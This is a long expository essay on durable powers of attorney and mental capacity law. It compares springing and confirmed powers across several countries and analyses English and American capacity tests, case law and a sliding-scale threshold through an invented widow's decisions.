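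The evidence on powers of attorney themselves still comes mostly from surveys of lawyers. *Survey Results* (English, 1996) reports on a survey answered by 854 members of an American Bar Association section. Whitton reports that 62 percent of them estimated that 1 percent or less of the powers they had drafted or knew about had been misused. Craft reports from the same survey that 40 percent knew of at least one misused power, and that the agent took half of the principal's assets on average. In a survey of estate lawyers published in 1995, 32 percent personally knew of abuse, mostly in one or two cases.

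The 2002 survey can make abuse look common or rare, depending on which figures a writer cites. Craft cites the 64 percent of lawyers who had encountered abuse in their own work and the 24 percent who had seen more than ten instances, while Whitton cites the 53 percent who had seen fewer than five. All three figures are consistent with a low rate of abuse, since a lawyer may have drafted a thousand powers over a long career. They are also consistent with a higher rate, because victims often stay silent and specialists' clients are probably not the people most at risk. Whitton says nobody has studied whether abuse is more common when people sign without a lawyer.

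Craft also counted appellate cases that mention abuse of a power of attorney, and found one or two a year around 1990 and between five and twelve a year from 2005 to 2012. Use of powers of attorney grew over the same period, so the count can't be used to judge whether the average agent became less honest.

No published study appears to compare abuse under immediate and springing powers. A simple comparison might mislead, since people who already distrust a relative may be more likely to ask for a trigger. In the 1993 survey of professionals in New York, 57 percent of the incidents took place while the principal was competent or before anyone had found her incompetent. Craft infers from this that springing powers could prevent much of the abuse. But families use a power of attorney to avoid court, so the figure would include many principals who had plainly lost capacity but had never been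 found incompetent. A springing power might already have taken effect for them.

Craft's best example is a woman he calls Gladys Smith, whose story is based on real events. In 1998, before a serious operation, she appointed her family's accountant as her agent in case she became incapacitated. She recovered, and the power did not take effect until 2004. Prosecutors later charged the accountant with stealing about $248,000 from her. The trigger kept her savings intact for six more years, and they helped to pay for home care costing around $100,000 a year. It did not protect her once the power took effect, and the theft was discovered only because a bank employee worried about an overdraft.

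### Putting the finding in public hands

Some American states have tried to add official oversight once the principal loses capacity. When Whitton wrote, North Carolina required the agent to register the power at that point and file yearly accounts with the court, unless the document waived the accounts. Whitton objects that such a duty brings back the question of incapacity even for an immediate power, because someone has to decide when the duty begins. She adds that many families would end up in the court proceeding they had hoped to avoid. Legislators who favour public confirmation accept some of that burden because they think an official should see the principal before anyone takes over her affairs.

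In Quebec, a person signs a protection mandate before a notary or two witnesses, but it has no effect until a court approves it, a step called homologation. The person named as agent first obtains medical and psychosocial assessments, usually from a doctor and a social worker, of what the principal can still do and what help she needs. The agent then applies to the court directly or hires a notary. *Utiliser le mandat de protection*, a guide from the Quebec legal education charity Éducaloi, explains that the notary drafts the application and usually presents it at the courthouse near the principal's home. The notary or a court official interviews the principal. Notice also goes to her relatives and to the Public Curator, the official responsible for protecting incapable adults. If nobody objects, the court can approve the mandate on the notary's report. If somebody does, the procedure changes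 and the guide advises seeing a lawyer. An earlier edition from Éducaloi warns that an agent cannot complete the process without a notary or lawyer, so even an undisputed case costs money.

In Switzerland an adult protection authority confirms advance mandates. In many cantons the authority is a panel that may include social workers and psychologists as well as lawyers. When it learns that someone has lost capacity, it checks the civil register for an advance mandate. Registration is voluntary, so the register may not list a mandate that exists. The authority then examines whether she made the mandate validly, whether she has in fact lost capacity, whether the person she chose is suitable, and whether she needs any further protection. If the chosen person accepts, the authority explains the duties and issues a document stating the powers, which a bank can rely on.

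The American certificate involves no check on the agent's suitability. If a son gambles away his house after his mother chooses him as her agent, a Swiss authority can refuse him, but a doctor who certifies her incapacity under section 109 has no say in who takes over. The Swiss authority can also demand accounts later or withdraw the powers, and the mandate ends by law if the principal regains capacity. Swiss law lets a husband or wife who lives with an incapable spouse handle ordinary finances without a mandate, so many couples need no approval for everyday matters.

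Under a Japanese Act of 1999, a voluntary guardianship contract takes effect only when the family court appoints someone to supervise the agent. The principal and her chosen agent sign the contract before a notary, who has it registered. When her judgment becomes insufficient, she, her spouse, a close relative or the agent may ask the court to appoint the supervisor. If someone other than the principal applies, she must consent unless she can no longer express her wishes. The supervisor checks the agent's work and reports to the court, and cannot be the agent's spouse, sibling, parent or child. The supervisor is commonly a lawyer or similar professional, whose fee comes out of the principal's money for as long as the arrangement lasts.

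Ireland's procedure is the lightest of the four. Since April 2023 it has applied to enduring powers, the Irish term for durable ones, made under its new capacity law. The principal registers the power with the Decision Support Service, a public body, soon after signing it, but registration gives the agent no authority. When the agent later has reason to believe that the principal lacks capacity for a decision the power covers, the agent notifies the Service and supplies professional evidence. The principal and the people she chose to have notified can object, and the power comes into force only once the Service has accepted the notification.

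Early registration gives the principal a chance to correct a defective document. If the widow's document lacks a signature, an Irish official should find out while she can still sign another. In Quebec, the court examines the mandate only after she has lost capacity, when a defect may be impossible to correct.

### How many mandates ever take effect

Confirmation by a court or public body protects a principal only if her family applies for it. If her agent does not apply, she is in the same position as a principal whose springing power was not triggered when it should have been, and officials will probably not hear of her.

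By September 2025, Germany's central register held more than 6.7 million advance documents, including powers of attorney, and Belgium registered 122,734 mandates in 2024. These figures don't show how many agents have had to act.

The Curateur public du Québec's *Statistiques sur les personnes bénéficiant d’une mesure de protection (2025-2026)* (2026) counts 14,051 approved mandates in effect on March 31, 2026, and 4,648 new ones in the preceding year. The agency's 2024 press release, *Journée mondiale de la procrastination*, cites a 2021 survey in which about four in ten adults had made a mandate. Quebec has some seven million adults, so that would be close to three million people, and about one signed mandate in 200 is in effect.

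Most of the other 199 people are presumably well, so this share does not measure failure. A better comparison would be with the number of people who signed a mandate and have since lost capacity, but Quebec does not publish it. Estimates of the number of Quebecers with dementia run well above 100,000. If, as a rough guess, four in ten of them signed a mandate and half of those can no longer manage their property, about 20,000 people would need approval for dementia alone. The 14,051 approved mandates fall short of that, even though they also cover strokes, head injuries and mental illness. Some families are therefore probably managing without approval, through joint accounts or a bank card and a shared password, though a different guess about the severity of dementia would change the size of the gap.

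The number of mandates in effect rose by only 392 during a year in which courts approved 4,648. About 4,250 must therefore have ended, no doubt mostly because the principal died. At that rate, an approved mandate lasts about three years on average. Many families may be applying late, perhaps when a house sale or a move to a nursing home forces them to, after a period in which nobody had clear authority. Or the principals may be very old. Quebec families do use the procedure, since nearly two thirds of the 7,204 adults who newly came under a protective measure that year did so through an approved mandate.

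Japan's record is much worse than Quebec's, even though Japan has more than 120 million people and Quebec about nine million. Japanese notaries draw up more than 10,000 voluntary guardianship contracts a year, but family courts receive fewer than 1,000 requests for a supervisor, and fewer than 3,000 contracts were in effect at the end of 2023. This is partly because people sign years before they need help, and many die without needing it. Cost is probably another reason, since requesting a supervisor commits the principal to paying one indefinitely. Many of these contracts also come with an ordinary power of attorney that the agent can use immediately and that doesn't end when the principal loses capacity. An agent who already has access to the principal's account therefore has little reason to request a supervisor, and a dishonest agent has a strong reason to avoid one.

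Japan's combined contracts show that requiring confirmation by a court or public body works only if the agent can't act without it. An agent who can already use the principal's bank account under another document can ignore the court. Without such a document, the agent has to apply, but the principal may go months without anyone able to pay her bills.

### Whose mistake is easier to bear

Immediate authority nearly eliminates missed triggers, because the daughter never has to prove that her mother lacks capacity. A bank may still refuse her, or she may fail to notice that her mother needs help. But from the day a capable principal signs, her agent can act for her while she can still decide for herself, which is also the effect of a false trigger. A principal who understood the document agreed to this, and can watch her agent and revoke the power, while one who downloaded a form and took it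 for an emergency measure is exposed without having chosen to be.

Public confirmation should make false triggers much rarer, because an official who has no stake in the money reads the evidence, and in Quebec someone also interviews the principal. But it delays every case, including the great majority in which the family is honest and the incapacity obvious, and it doesn't help where nobody applies. Confirmation is probably worth the delay for an isolated principal with substantial savings and one relative who may not be trustworthy. A principal who has a reliable agent and a second person willing to check the statements would do better with an immediate power.

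Neither arrangement suits the widow with early dementia well. Under an immediate power, her daughter could sell the house and leave the weekly budget to her mother, but the law would not require her to leave it. A court could hear evidence about both tasks, but only on one day, and the widow's abilities may be different by the time a buyer makes an offer.

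## Capacity judged one decision at a time

English law sets no single date on which the widow's decisions pass to her daughter. The daughter may decide whether to sell the house while her mother still manages the weekly budget, and when another decision comes up, she has to ask again whether her mother can make it. These rules come from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales and binds nurses, social workers and judges as well as agents. Under the Act, a person can lack capacity only "in relation to a matter" and only at "the material time". A finding that the widow can't decide about her house therefore doesn't stop her from refusing an injection or lending money to a nephew.

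### The Act's test

Three of the Act's principles protect the widow's authority to decide. Everyone must assume she has capacity unless someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her do so. A foolish decision doesn't by itself prove that she lacks capacity.

The presumption of capacity matters most when there is little evidence. *Presumption of capacity*, by the lawyers Karim and Hurst, describes a May 2025 ruling by the Court of Protection, the specialist court for these cases. The court held that the presumption still applies when a person refuses an assessment, and it gave limited weight to experts who had only read the case papers. By contrast, an American power of attorney that takes effect when the principal refuses an examination treats the refusal as enough to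 give the agent authority.

Under the duty to help, a challenge to someone's capacity fails unless the challenger shows that people took all practicable steps to help that person decide, as Lord Stephens explained in the Supreme Court's judgment in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021). JB was an autistic man who wanted sexual relationships but did not accept that a woman could withdraw her consent. His council hired a psychologist to work with him on consent. For the widow, help might mean a one-page summary of the offer in large print.

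If help fails, the assessor considers four abilities. The widow must be able to understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate her choice. The information can be explained in simple words or pictures, and she only has to remember it long enough to decide. She can answer by blinking or squeezing a hand, according to the official guide *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* (2026).

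Lacking any one of these abilities amounts to incapacity, but only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. The impairment may be temporary and need not be a recognized diagnosis. *Taking capacity seriously?* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of somebody unconscious after an accident. The impairment must also make her unable to decide, so dementia that only makes the decision harder than it used to be is not enough.

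The Law Commission found the arguments for and against requiring an impairment finely balanced. It kept the requirement mainly so that the law would not apply to large numbers of people who make unusual choices. A man who can't assess an offer for his house because he reads little English needs a translator, and the Act gives nobody authority to decide for him.

### Ability before diagnosis

Under the Act's official Code of Practice, published in 2007, assessors were to look for an impairment first and then for its effect on the decision. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2013 that this order was backwards, and the Supreme Court confirmed the point in *JB*. An assessor must first establish that the person is unable to make the decision, and only then ask whether an impairment is the reason.

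The order in which an assessor considers the two conditions matters because of how people reason, even though it makes no logical difference, since a person must meet both to lack capacity. An assessor who starts from the widow's dementia can easily use it to explain anything odd she says about the house. If the assessor starts from the offer instead, her diagnosis becomes relevant only after the assessor finds something she can't do in deciding on it.

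*CT (Capacity), Re* (Theis, 2025) shows what happens when a judge merges the two stages. CT was a man in his fifties who had suffered a head injury at twelve and had spent long periods living on the street. When he was in hospital, the doctors mostly thought he couldn't decide where to live and what care to accept, but the social workers thought he could.

The first judge's list of the information CT had to weigh included the fact that he had mental impairments which affected his decisions. The judge then found that CT could not weigh this fact. CT's lawyer pointed out on appeal that this reasoning was circular, because it treated CT's impairment as the reason he could not weigh the impairment's effect. Theis agreed, and wrote that this approach risked making a finding of incapacity inevitable for anyone with a mental impairment.

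Theis also criticized the judge for not explaining why he rejected the more recent assessments. By the time of those assessments, CT had given up the idea of returning to the street and had told one assessor, "I can't do anything without help." Theis sent the case back to the same judge without ruling that CT had capacity.

Her judgment separates insight, a clinical idea, from capacity, a legal one. The widow might deny having dementia and still know what her house is worth and where she would live if she sold it. Her denial would matter only if it stopped her from using a fact the decision depends on. For example, she might refuse help at home because she believes she still cooks every day, when there is no food in the house. An assessor who relies on lack of insight must write down what it means in the widow's case and how it affects the decision.

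Official guidance does not yet reflect the case law. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the government has never revised the 2007 Code, and the timing of a replacement is unclear. The April 2026 version of the LP12 guide, which many families will read instead of a judgment, still puts the question about the mind or brain first.

### What a person has to understand

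The four abilities are hard to apply until someone defines the decision and the information relevant to it. JB's case depended on that definition. The first judge treated the decision as whether to consent to sexual relations, and held that JB did not have to understand that the other person must consent too. The higher courts defined it as whether to engage in sexual relations, because JB wanted to initiate them. The other person's consent then became part of the relevant information, so JB's failure to understand it counted against his having capacity, even though his understanding had not changed. Whoever defines the decision can therefore largely determine whether a person is found to have capacity.

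The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences, for the person herself and for others, of deciding either way or not deciding at all. But under *JB*, courts may not require her to foresee more consequences, or analyze them in more detail, than people whose capacity nobody doubts. Many people sell a house without being able to explain the tax on the sale, so the widow doesn't have to explain it either.

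The assessor must also tell the widow the relevant information. Theis wrote that the person need not identify it for herself. Asking the widow "what could go wrong if you sell?" and counting a brief answer against her tests her knowledge of the property market. A fair assessor would explain the main risks and then find out what she thinks of them.

In *A Local Authority v AC & Ors (Consent to Marriage)*, Hayden (2026) had to decide what AC, a 20-year-old woman with a moderate learning disability, needed to understand before she could agree to meet an expert. Her relatives faced prosecution for causing her to marry when she lacked the capacity to consent, and they wanted the expert to assess whether she had in fact had that capacity. The list came to ten points, some of them difficult, such as the fact that the relatives could obtain the report and never disclose it. The lawyers then turned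 the material into ten plain statements for AC, including that the expert "must tell the judge the truth, not pick a side".

The plain statements are a good model for any assessor. Requiring capacity to agree to a capacity assessment is harder to defend as a general rule. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), a commentary by barristers, treats the requirement as specific to AC's unusual case, since otherwise the preliminary assessment might itself need a preliminary assessment. According to the report, the assessor normally decides whether to assess. A daughter wondering whether her mother can sell the house therefore doesn't first have to establish that her mother can consent to being assessed.

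### Marrying, or marrying a particular man

English judges disagree about how narrowly to define a decision, and marriage has become the test case. In November 2025 a judge named Trowell ruled in the case of EKK, whom Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection considers correct legal test* describes as an elderly woman with dementia. She had been with her partner for eight or nine years, and the council suspected him of mismanaging her money. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Stockport MBC v EKK* (2025), an expert had found that she had capacity to marry but not to make decisions about her finances or her contact with others.

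The council argued that the court should ask whether EKK could decide to marry this man. Its lawyer proposed five unfavorable pieces of information about him that she would need to weigh. Trowell refused and asked only whether she could decide to marry. He thought an earlier Court of Appeal decision required this. He also objected that the council's approach would make a court choose which facts about a fiancé mattered, which no court does for people whose capacity is not in doubt. Mellor (2026) defends the ruling in *Marriage, capacity & the limits of protection* and warns of judicial "spouse vetting".

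Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity to marry* objects that the Court of Appeal case concerned whether a woman could decide to live with her husband, and that *JB* has since required courts to define decisions by the actual facts. It also argues that vetting will happen anyway, because if EKK lacks capacity to decide about contact with her partner, the people who control that contact can keep her from reaching the register office.

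Hayden kept the general question in AC's case in July 2026 and made the test simpler. Each person must understand that they are agreeing to join their lives, that they want others to recognize their new status, and that marrying and ending a marriage both require a formal process. They don't have to understand the financial consequences, which many couples never consider. Hayden worried that a harder test would most affect women who can have a family only through marriage. But he also required capacity to engage in sexual relations, even for couples who don't plan to have them. Another judge at the same level had ruled the opposite in 2021, and 39 Essex Chambers want an appeal court to settle the conflict.

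The case for asking the general question is stronger for marriage than for most other decisions. If the widow can't decide about her house, her daughter can decide for her. But the Act doesn't allow anyone to consent to marriage on another person's behalf, so if EKK is found to lack capacity, neither EKK nor anyone else can make the choice.

A house sale also involves a particular offer. Asking whether the widow understands what selling a house is would miss her difficulty with comparing this price with others and planning where to go. The narrow question is better here, but it carries the risk illustrated by the council's list in EKK's case. A daughter who dislikes the buyer could fill the list with her own objections, whereas a fair list would include the reasons to accept.

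Only a broad definition is practical for small, repeated choices, since nobody will assess the widow's capacity before each trip to the supermarket. Courts also group decisions. Poole (2021) dealt with the capacity of a 69-year-old woman with dementia under seven headings, including her residence, her care, marriage, and all her property and affairs. Judging each heading separately lets a court record partial capacity, which an all-or-nothing certificate doesn't allow.

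### When an English agent may act

England's durable power is the lasting power of attorney, which an agent cannot use until a public office has registered it. The principal signs one document for property and another for health and welfare, and the two take effect under different conditions.

For property, the mother can let her daughter act as soon as the document is registered or only once the mother has lost capacity. Even if the daughter can act from registration, she needs her mother's permission while her mother still has capacity, as the government page *Property and financial affairs attorneys* explains. That makes the English version somewhat safer in principle than an American immediate power. In practice, the protection depends on the daughter seeking permission, because a bank clerk can't tell from a registered document whether her mother agreed to a particular payment.

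For health and welfare, the principal has no such choice. Her agent may make a decision only if the principal lacks capacity for it or the agent reasonably believes she does. The Act does not require a doctor's certificate. It makes the agent's authority subject to its principles, so the daughter has to presume that her mother can decide, help her to do so, and accept choices she thinks unwise. To restrain her mother, the daughter must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint must be proportionate.

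Under the English welfare power, the agent therefore judges the principal's capacity separately for each decision. This suits a principal with partial capacity far better than a single certificate does, but it gives up the outside check that made springing powers attractive. An agent who is honestly and reasonably mistaken still has authority, so some agents will act for principals who could have decided for themselves. There is good reason to allow this, because few people would help a relative dress or see a doctor if every misjudgment about capacity made their help unlawful.

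Judging capacity one decision at a time works best when someone besides the agent is present and must also consider capacity. A surgeon who hears a daughter consent to her mother's operation can talk to the mother and disagree that she lacks capacity. A bank, however, seldom meets the customer. If a property power begins only on incapacity, the bank may reasonably ask for new evidence with each large transaction, since last month's finding concerned a different decision. A principal who wants her bills paid without argument has good reason to let the power take effect on registration.

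### The American four abilities

Many American doctors use a model that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988, based on what American courts had required of patients. A patient with capacity can express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate her own situation and its likely consequences, and reason about the options. In this model, retaining information is part of understanding it, and reasoning roughly corresponds to the "use or weigh" requirement in English law.

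Appreciation, the ability to apply information to oneself, has no direct counterpart in the English Act. A patient may understand that untreated gangrene kills people but be convinced that it can't kill her.

English law once took a similar approach. Ruck Keene and colleagues recount a 1994 case about a psychiatric patient with schizophrenia who refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. The judge divided the decision into taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it. He found that the patient could do all three despite his illness and had the right to refuse.

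Parliament left belief out of the abilities that the 2005 Act requires for capacity, but a patient's beliefs can still affect those abilities. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2024, in a passage that Theis quotes, that a patient's disbelief does not settle whether they have capacity. However, a patient who rejects a medical consensus that others can verify may be unable to understand or weigh it.

The American model has the advantage of requiring the assessor to say which problem the patient has, whereas an English assessor can describe delusion, impulsiveness and poor reasoning in the same words. But a separate test of appreciation could also lead to the mistake in CT's case if the assessor treats disagreement with a diagnosis as a failure to appreciate it. Appelbaum and Grisso later guarded against this by counting a belief against a patient only if it was seriously unrealistic, arose from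 her impairment, and bore on the treatment decision.

The 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, which also sets out a procedure for finding incapacity, has a shorter test than either. To make a treatment decision, a patient must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits, and be willing and able to communicate it, with help if she needs it. The text does not mention weighing or appreciation, though a doctor could say that a patient who thinks she is immune to gangrene does not understand the consequences of refusing surgery.

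The test for appointing an agent is easier still to meet. The patient must recognize the person she is naming and understand in general terms the relationship between them. The Uniform Law Commission gives the example of a patient who can't understand the risks of particular treatments, but knows that she wants her adult child to make her medical decisions and that an appointment would make this happen. She can appoint her child even though she can't give instructions about those treatments.

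A principal with early dementia may be able to sign a health-care power after she has lost the capacity to make the decisions it covers, which helps families who leave planning late. The same test applies to revoking an appointment, so she can also dismiss an agent who treats her badly. But a persuasive relative could get her to dismiss a good agent and appoint him instead, since she would only have to know who he is and, broadly, what the appointment means.

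### The widow's decisions, one by one

Suppose the widow lives in England and an assessor has explained each of five decisions to her in plain words. The answers in the table are invented.

| Decision | Understand | Retain | Use or weigh | Communicate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the weekly budget | Yes, she follows her bank statement | Yes, with a written list | Yes, she buys less when money is short | Yes | She decides |
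| Name her daughter as agent | Yes, she knows what her daughter could do | Yes | Yes, she explains why she prefers her to her sons | Yes | She decides |
| Lend a nephew £5,000 | Yes, she knows he may not repay it | Yes | Yes, helping him matters more to her than the money | Yes | She decides |
| Have a cataract operation | Yes, in simple words | For about half an hour | Yes, within that time | Yes | She decides |
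| Accept an offer for the house | Yes, she can state the price and the moving date | Yes | No, she plans to go on living there after the sale | Yes | Her daughter may decide, if dementia is the cause |

The sale of the house is the only decision that passes from the widow to her daughter. The widow knows that the buyers will move in, and can say so, but she can't use that information, and she keeps planning Christmas in its dining room. If she recognized that she would have to leave and accepted a low price because she liked the young couple buying the house, she would meet the "use or weigh" test, and her daughter would have to let her sell.

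The loan may well be the worst decision in the table, but it is still hers to make because she has her own reasons for it. The operation is also her decision, although the hospital will probably have to explain it to her again on the day.

A full assessment of all five decisions would require twenty answers, and few families would attempt one. The presumption of capacity makes it unnecessary, because the widow keeps making her own decisions until somebody has a reason to doubt her capacity to make a particular one.

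### When "use or weigh" hides a disagreement

The daughter's authority over the house depends on whether the widow can weigh the offer, which is the hardest ability to check. An assessor can test understanding by asking the widow to explain the offer, and retention by asking again later, but has to infer weighing from her reasons and her choice. If she gives few reasons, the assessor has to rely mostly on the choice. If she chooses to stay, a doctor who thinks she should leave because the stairs are steep may conclude that she has failed to weigh the risk of falling. But she may have weighed it and decided that she would rather risk falling at home than live in a care home.

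Critics of the functional test say that "use or weigh" lets assessors find someone incapable for making a choice the assessors dislike. Theis recognized this danger when she warned against "pathologising disagreements". The critics are right that the wording leaves room for this, and the 2005 Act's protection of unwise choices doesn't remove it, because an assessor can always claim to object to the person's reasoning rather than the choice.

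Ruck Keene and colleagues examined how judges reason about capacity in 40 published disputes from the Court of Protection's first ten years. The judges found that the person had capacity in 13 cases, lacked it in 22, and had it for some issues but not others in 5. When they found incapacity and named the missing ability, they cited the ability to "use or weigh" information in all but two cases.

That is what the critics would expect, but it would also happen if every judge were scrupulous. Disputes about people who can't communicate or can't understand a simple explanation rarely reach court. The contested cases are mostly about people who can discuss the decision but whose reasoning looks wrong to someone. To test the criticism, researchers would need to compare people who reason equally well but differ in whether assessors like their choices, which they can't do by counting the abilities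 that judges cite.

In 18 of the 40 cases, the person kept the right to make at least one disputed decision, so judges were not simply approving whatever professionals proposed. But judges discussed in only 23 cases whether anyone had taken practical steps to help the person decide. The Act makes such steps a condition of finding incapacity, so this is a poor record, although perhaps nobody disputed the point in some of the other 17.

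Defenders of the test answer that when assessors have to give reasons, their errors can be found. CT won his appeal because the first judge had written down what he thought CT could not weigh, which showed that his reasoning was circular. Theis praised the council's assessment form, which required the social worker to name the decision, list the relevant information, record the help given and assess each ability in turn. Some of the doctors' assessments had been less structured. If a certificate states only that the principal lacks capacity, an appeal judge has no reasoning to examine.

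This is a good answer for cases that reach a court, but most never do. The daughter who decides at home that her mother can't weigh an offer doesn't write a judgment, but she could at least keep a dated note of what she explained, how she tried to help, and what her mother said. Even then, faulty logic is easier to detect in written reasons than dislike of the person's choice, since a capable assessor can write a plausible explanation for either conclusion. The daughter should also ask herself whether she would have doubted her mother's reasoning if it had led to the choice she wanted.

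## A threshold that moves with what is at stake

The sliding scale is the view that doctors and courts should deliberately raise the standard of capacity, or the proof required of it, as the stakes rise. Most families already vary their scrutiny this way without a theory. The widow's daughter will probably shrug if her mother orders nine jars of marmalade, but if her mother accepts a low offer for the house, she will want to know whether her mother understood it.

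### Where the idea comes from

The President's Commission, which Congress set up to study ethical problems in medicine, gave the idea official standing in *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982). It thought the same patient might be able to decide about a minor drug but not about amputating a gangrenous limb. When a decision could seriously affect the patient's welfare, the Commission wanted more certainty that she had the capacity to make it. It would accept less capacity, and less scrutiny of whether she had it, when the consequences were minor.

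The bioethicist James Drane turned this idea into a three-tier standard of capacity in articles published in 1984 and 1985. If a treatment is safe, effective and plainly in the patient's interest, she need only be aware of her situation and go along with what the doctors propose. If the benefit is doubtful or the alternatives carry real risks of their own, she must understand the options and choose on the basis of that understanding. The strictest tier covers choices that look dangerous and contrary to reason, such as refusing life-saving treatment. For these, she must appreciate what the choice means for her and give reasons that fit her own beliefs.

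The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the fullest defense of a moving threshold in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that a standard of competence has to balance a patient's well-being against her interest in deciding for herself. No standard can fully protect both, since a strict one stops some people from making choices they could have made and a lax one leaves others to harm themselves. They therefore set the level by comparing the expected results of the patient's choice with those of the alternatives. A patient who agrees to a lumbar puncture for suspected meningitis needs little competence, while one who refuses surgery for simple appendicitis needs a great deal.

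### More ability or more proof

The claim that riskier choices need more capacity can mean that the person must be able to do more, or that she needs only the usual ability but others should be surer she has it.

Suppose the ability to decide could be scored out of ten, and the widow scores six. On the ability version of the sliding scale, a grocery order might require a three and a house sale a seven, so she may order her groceries but not sell her house, however certain everyone is of her score. On the proof version, both decisions require a five. An assessor who has talked to her for ten minutes thinks she is probably above five but could be at four. That is enough evidence for the groceries. For the house, he should assess her for longer, and if that confirms the six, she may sell.

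The Commission's report contains both versions, which probably explains some of the later confusion. Drane's tiers are an ability version, since a patient must give reasons in the strictest tier but not in the easiest. Buchanan and Brock also write of higher and lower levels of competence, but their argument from the two kinds of mistake supports the proof version at least as well.

A decision's complexity is separate from its stakes. A house sale involves more information than a grocery order, so the widow may fail the same test on the house that she passes on the groceries, even without a sliding scale. The difference between complexity and stakes is clearer in decisions that are simple but grave, such as whether to switch off a ventilator.

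### Deriving the threshold

The proof version can be made exact. Let p be the probability that the principal lacks capacity for the decision. M is the loss from a missed trigger, and W is the wrong done by a false one. Leaving her alone has an expected cost of p × M, and intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Intervening is therefore better when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M).

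Only the ratio of W to M matters, so the units can be anything. The figures below are invented.

| Step | W | M | Intervene if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter rewrites the grocery order | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The daughter takes over the decision about the house | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| The daughter delays the sale for two weeks | 5 | 45 | 10% |

Buying too much marmalade costs a woman almost nothing, but she has a real grievance if her daughter overrides her shopping choices when she is capable of making them. The daughter should therefore be nearly certain that her mother lacks the capacity to make those choices before she interferes. Losing the house on bad terms is far worse, so for that decision the threshold falls to a 30 percent probability that her mother lacks capacity.

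The threshold falls only because M rose faster than W. W rose too, because overruling a capable woman about her home is a much greater wrong than overruling her about marmalade. If W for the house had been 280, the threshold would have stayed at 80 percent. Defenders of the sliding scale tend to assume that the harm from a bad choice grows faster than the wrong of taking the choice away. This is plausible for a house, which a person can lose permanently, but it needs to be argued for each kind of decision.

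The delay has a low threshold because it can be undone. If the widow turns out to have capacity, she sells two weeks late, so W is 5 instead of 30. M is also smaller, at 45, because the delay averts the loss only if somebody assesses her correctly in that time. If nobody assesses her, the delay averts nothing, and no probability of incapacity justifies it.

The option of a reversible step also changes when the irreversible one makes sense. Suppose the daughter puts the chance of incapacity at 40 percent. If she could only do nothing or take over, she should take over, because the expected loss is 28 (0.4 × 70) from doing nothing and 18 (0.6 × 30) from taking over. Delaying has an expected loss of 13, which combines the inconvenience if her mother is capable (0.6 × 5) with the loss the delay fails to prevent if she isn't (0.4 × 25). If the daughter can delay, taking over is the best option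 only when the chance of incapacity is above 50 percent. People who argue for a low threshold because the stakes are high should therefore first check whether a delay would be enough.

A low threshold delays many people who have capacity. If a rule delays everyone whose chance of incapacity is exactly 10 percent, nine in ten of the people it delays have capacity. That error rate is tolerable when the consequence is a two-week delay, but it would be outrageous if the consequence were a guardianship.

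In this calculation, the stakes change the threshold but not the definition of capacity. The ability version instead requires more ability for riskier decisions, which raises p, the probability that the principal lacks capacity. An assessor who requires more ability because the house is valuable, and also accepts weaker proof of incapacity for that reason, counts the house's value twice.

### Competent to say yes but not to say no

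In *Lane v. Candura* (1978), a Massachusetts appeals court held that Rosaria Candura, a 77-year-old widow with gangrene in her foot and lower leg, was competent and could refuse an amputation. She had agreed to the operation and then changed her mind, and her daughter had asked a court for authority to consent in her place. The appeals court remarked that nobody had questioned Mrs. Candura's competence until she withdrew her consent.

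On a sliding scale, the hospital's behavior looks correct, because accepting the amputation was safe and so needed little competence, while refusing it might kill her and so needed a lot. Mark Wicclair, a philosopher, argued in the journal *Bioethics* in 1991 that something must be wrong with a standard that gives this result. A patient who can compare life after surgery with the likely course of the gangrene has done the same mental work whichever she picks. If her abilities are good enough for her to accept surgery, it is hard to see why they aren't good enough for her to refuse it. A patient who may only agree hasn't really been given a decision. Wicclair accepted that capacity varies from one decision to another, but he objected to letting risk alone raise the standard.

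Brock replied that the asymmetry is to be expected, because a finding of competence settles whether others should let a choice stand, and they have more reason to let a harmless choice stand than a fatal one. This is consistent, but it makes "competent" partly a verdict on the choice, which a functional test was supposed to prevent. In 1997 the philosopher Ian Wilks offered the analogy of a tightrope walker who might be competent to cross with a net below but not without one, though the rope and the steps are identical. The analogy shows that danger can matter to whether somebody should attempt a task. It fits the patient less well, because the walker without a net needs to be more reliable over many steps, whereas Mrs. Candura had one comparison to make and had either made it or not.

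The proof version gives a better answer. Mrs. Candura's ability was the same whichever way she chose, and so was the test. Her choice changes only how much doubt a doctor can accept. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she lacks capacity, acting on her consent risks little, but acting on her refusal risks her life, so he has reason to examine her again before accepting it. Once he is sure she has capacity, her refusal stands however bad the consequences. On the ability version, she could still lose the right to decide after a perfect assessment.

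This doesn't remove the asymmetry in practice. A hospital that reassesses only the patients who refuse will overrule some capable ones and miss the incapable ones who agreed. Those who agreed also lose the protection of a surrogate, who might have declined an operation the patient didn't understand. A partial remedy is to apply the same scrutiny to every amputation decision, whatever the patient's answer.

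In 1990, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert proposed instead calling a patient competent if she can make the decision rationally, admitting that competent people sometimes choose irrationally, and then arguing openly about whether overruling her is justified. This is more honest than raising the standard until she fails it. But English and American law generally forbid doctors to overrule a competent adult for her own good, so adopting the proposal would mean either accepting more fatal refusals or weakening that rule.

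### The price of being overruled

Wicclair's objection concerns who may refuse. A more basic complaint is that the formula assumes its own conclusion. Nobody can measure W, so two people can agree on everything else in the formula and still get very different thresholds. If the daughter thinks autonomy matters only because people usually know what is good for them, she will set W low whenever her mother chooses badly, and the threshold will fall close to zero. Someone who thinks overruling a capable adult is wrong whatever it prevents will set W so high that only certainty justifies intervening.

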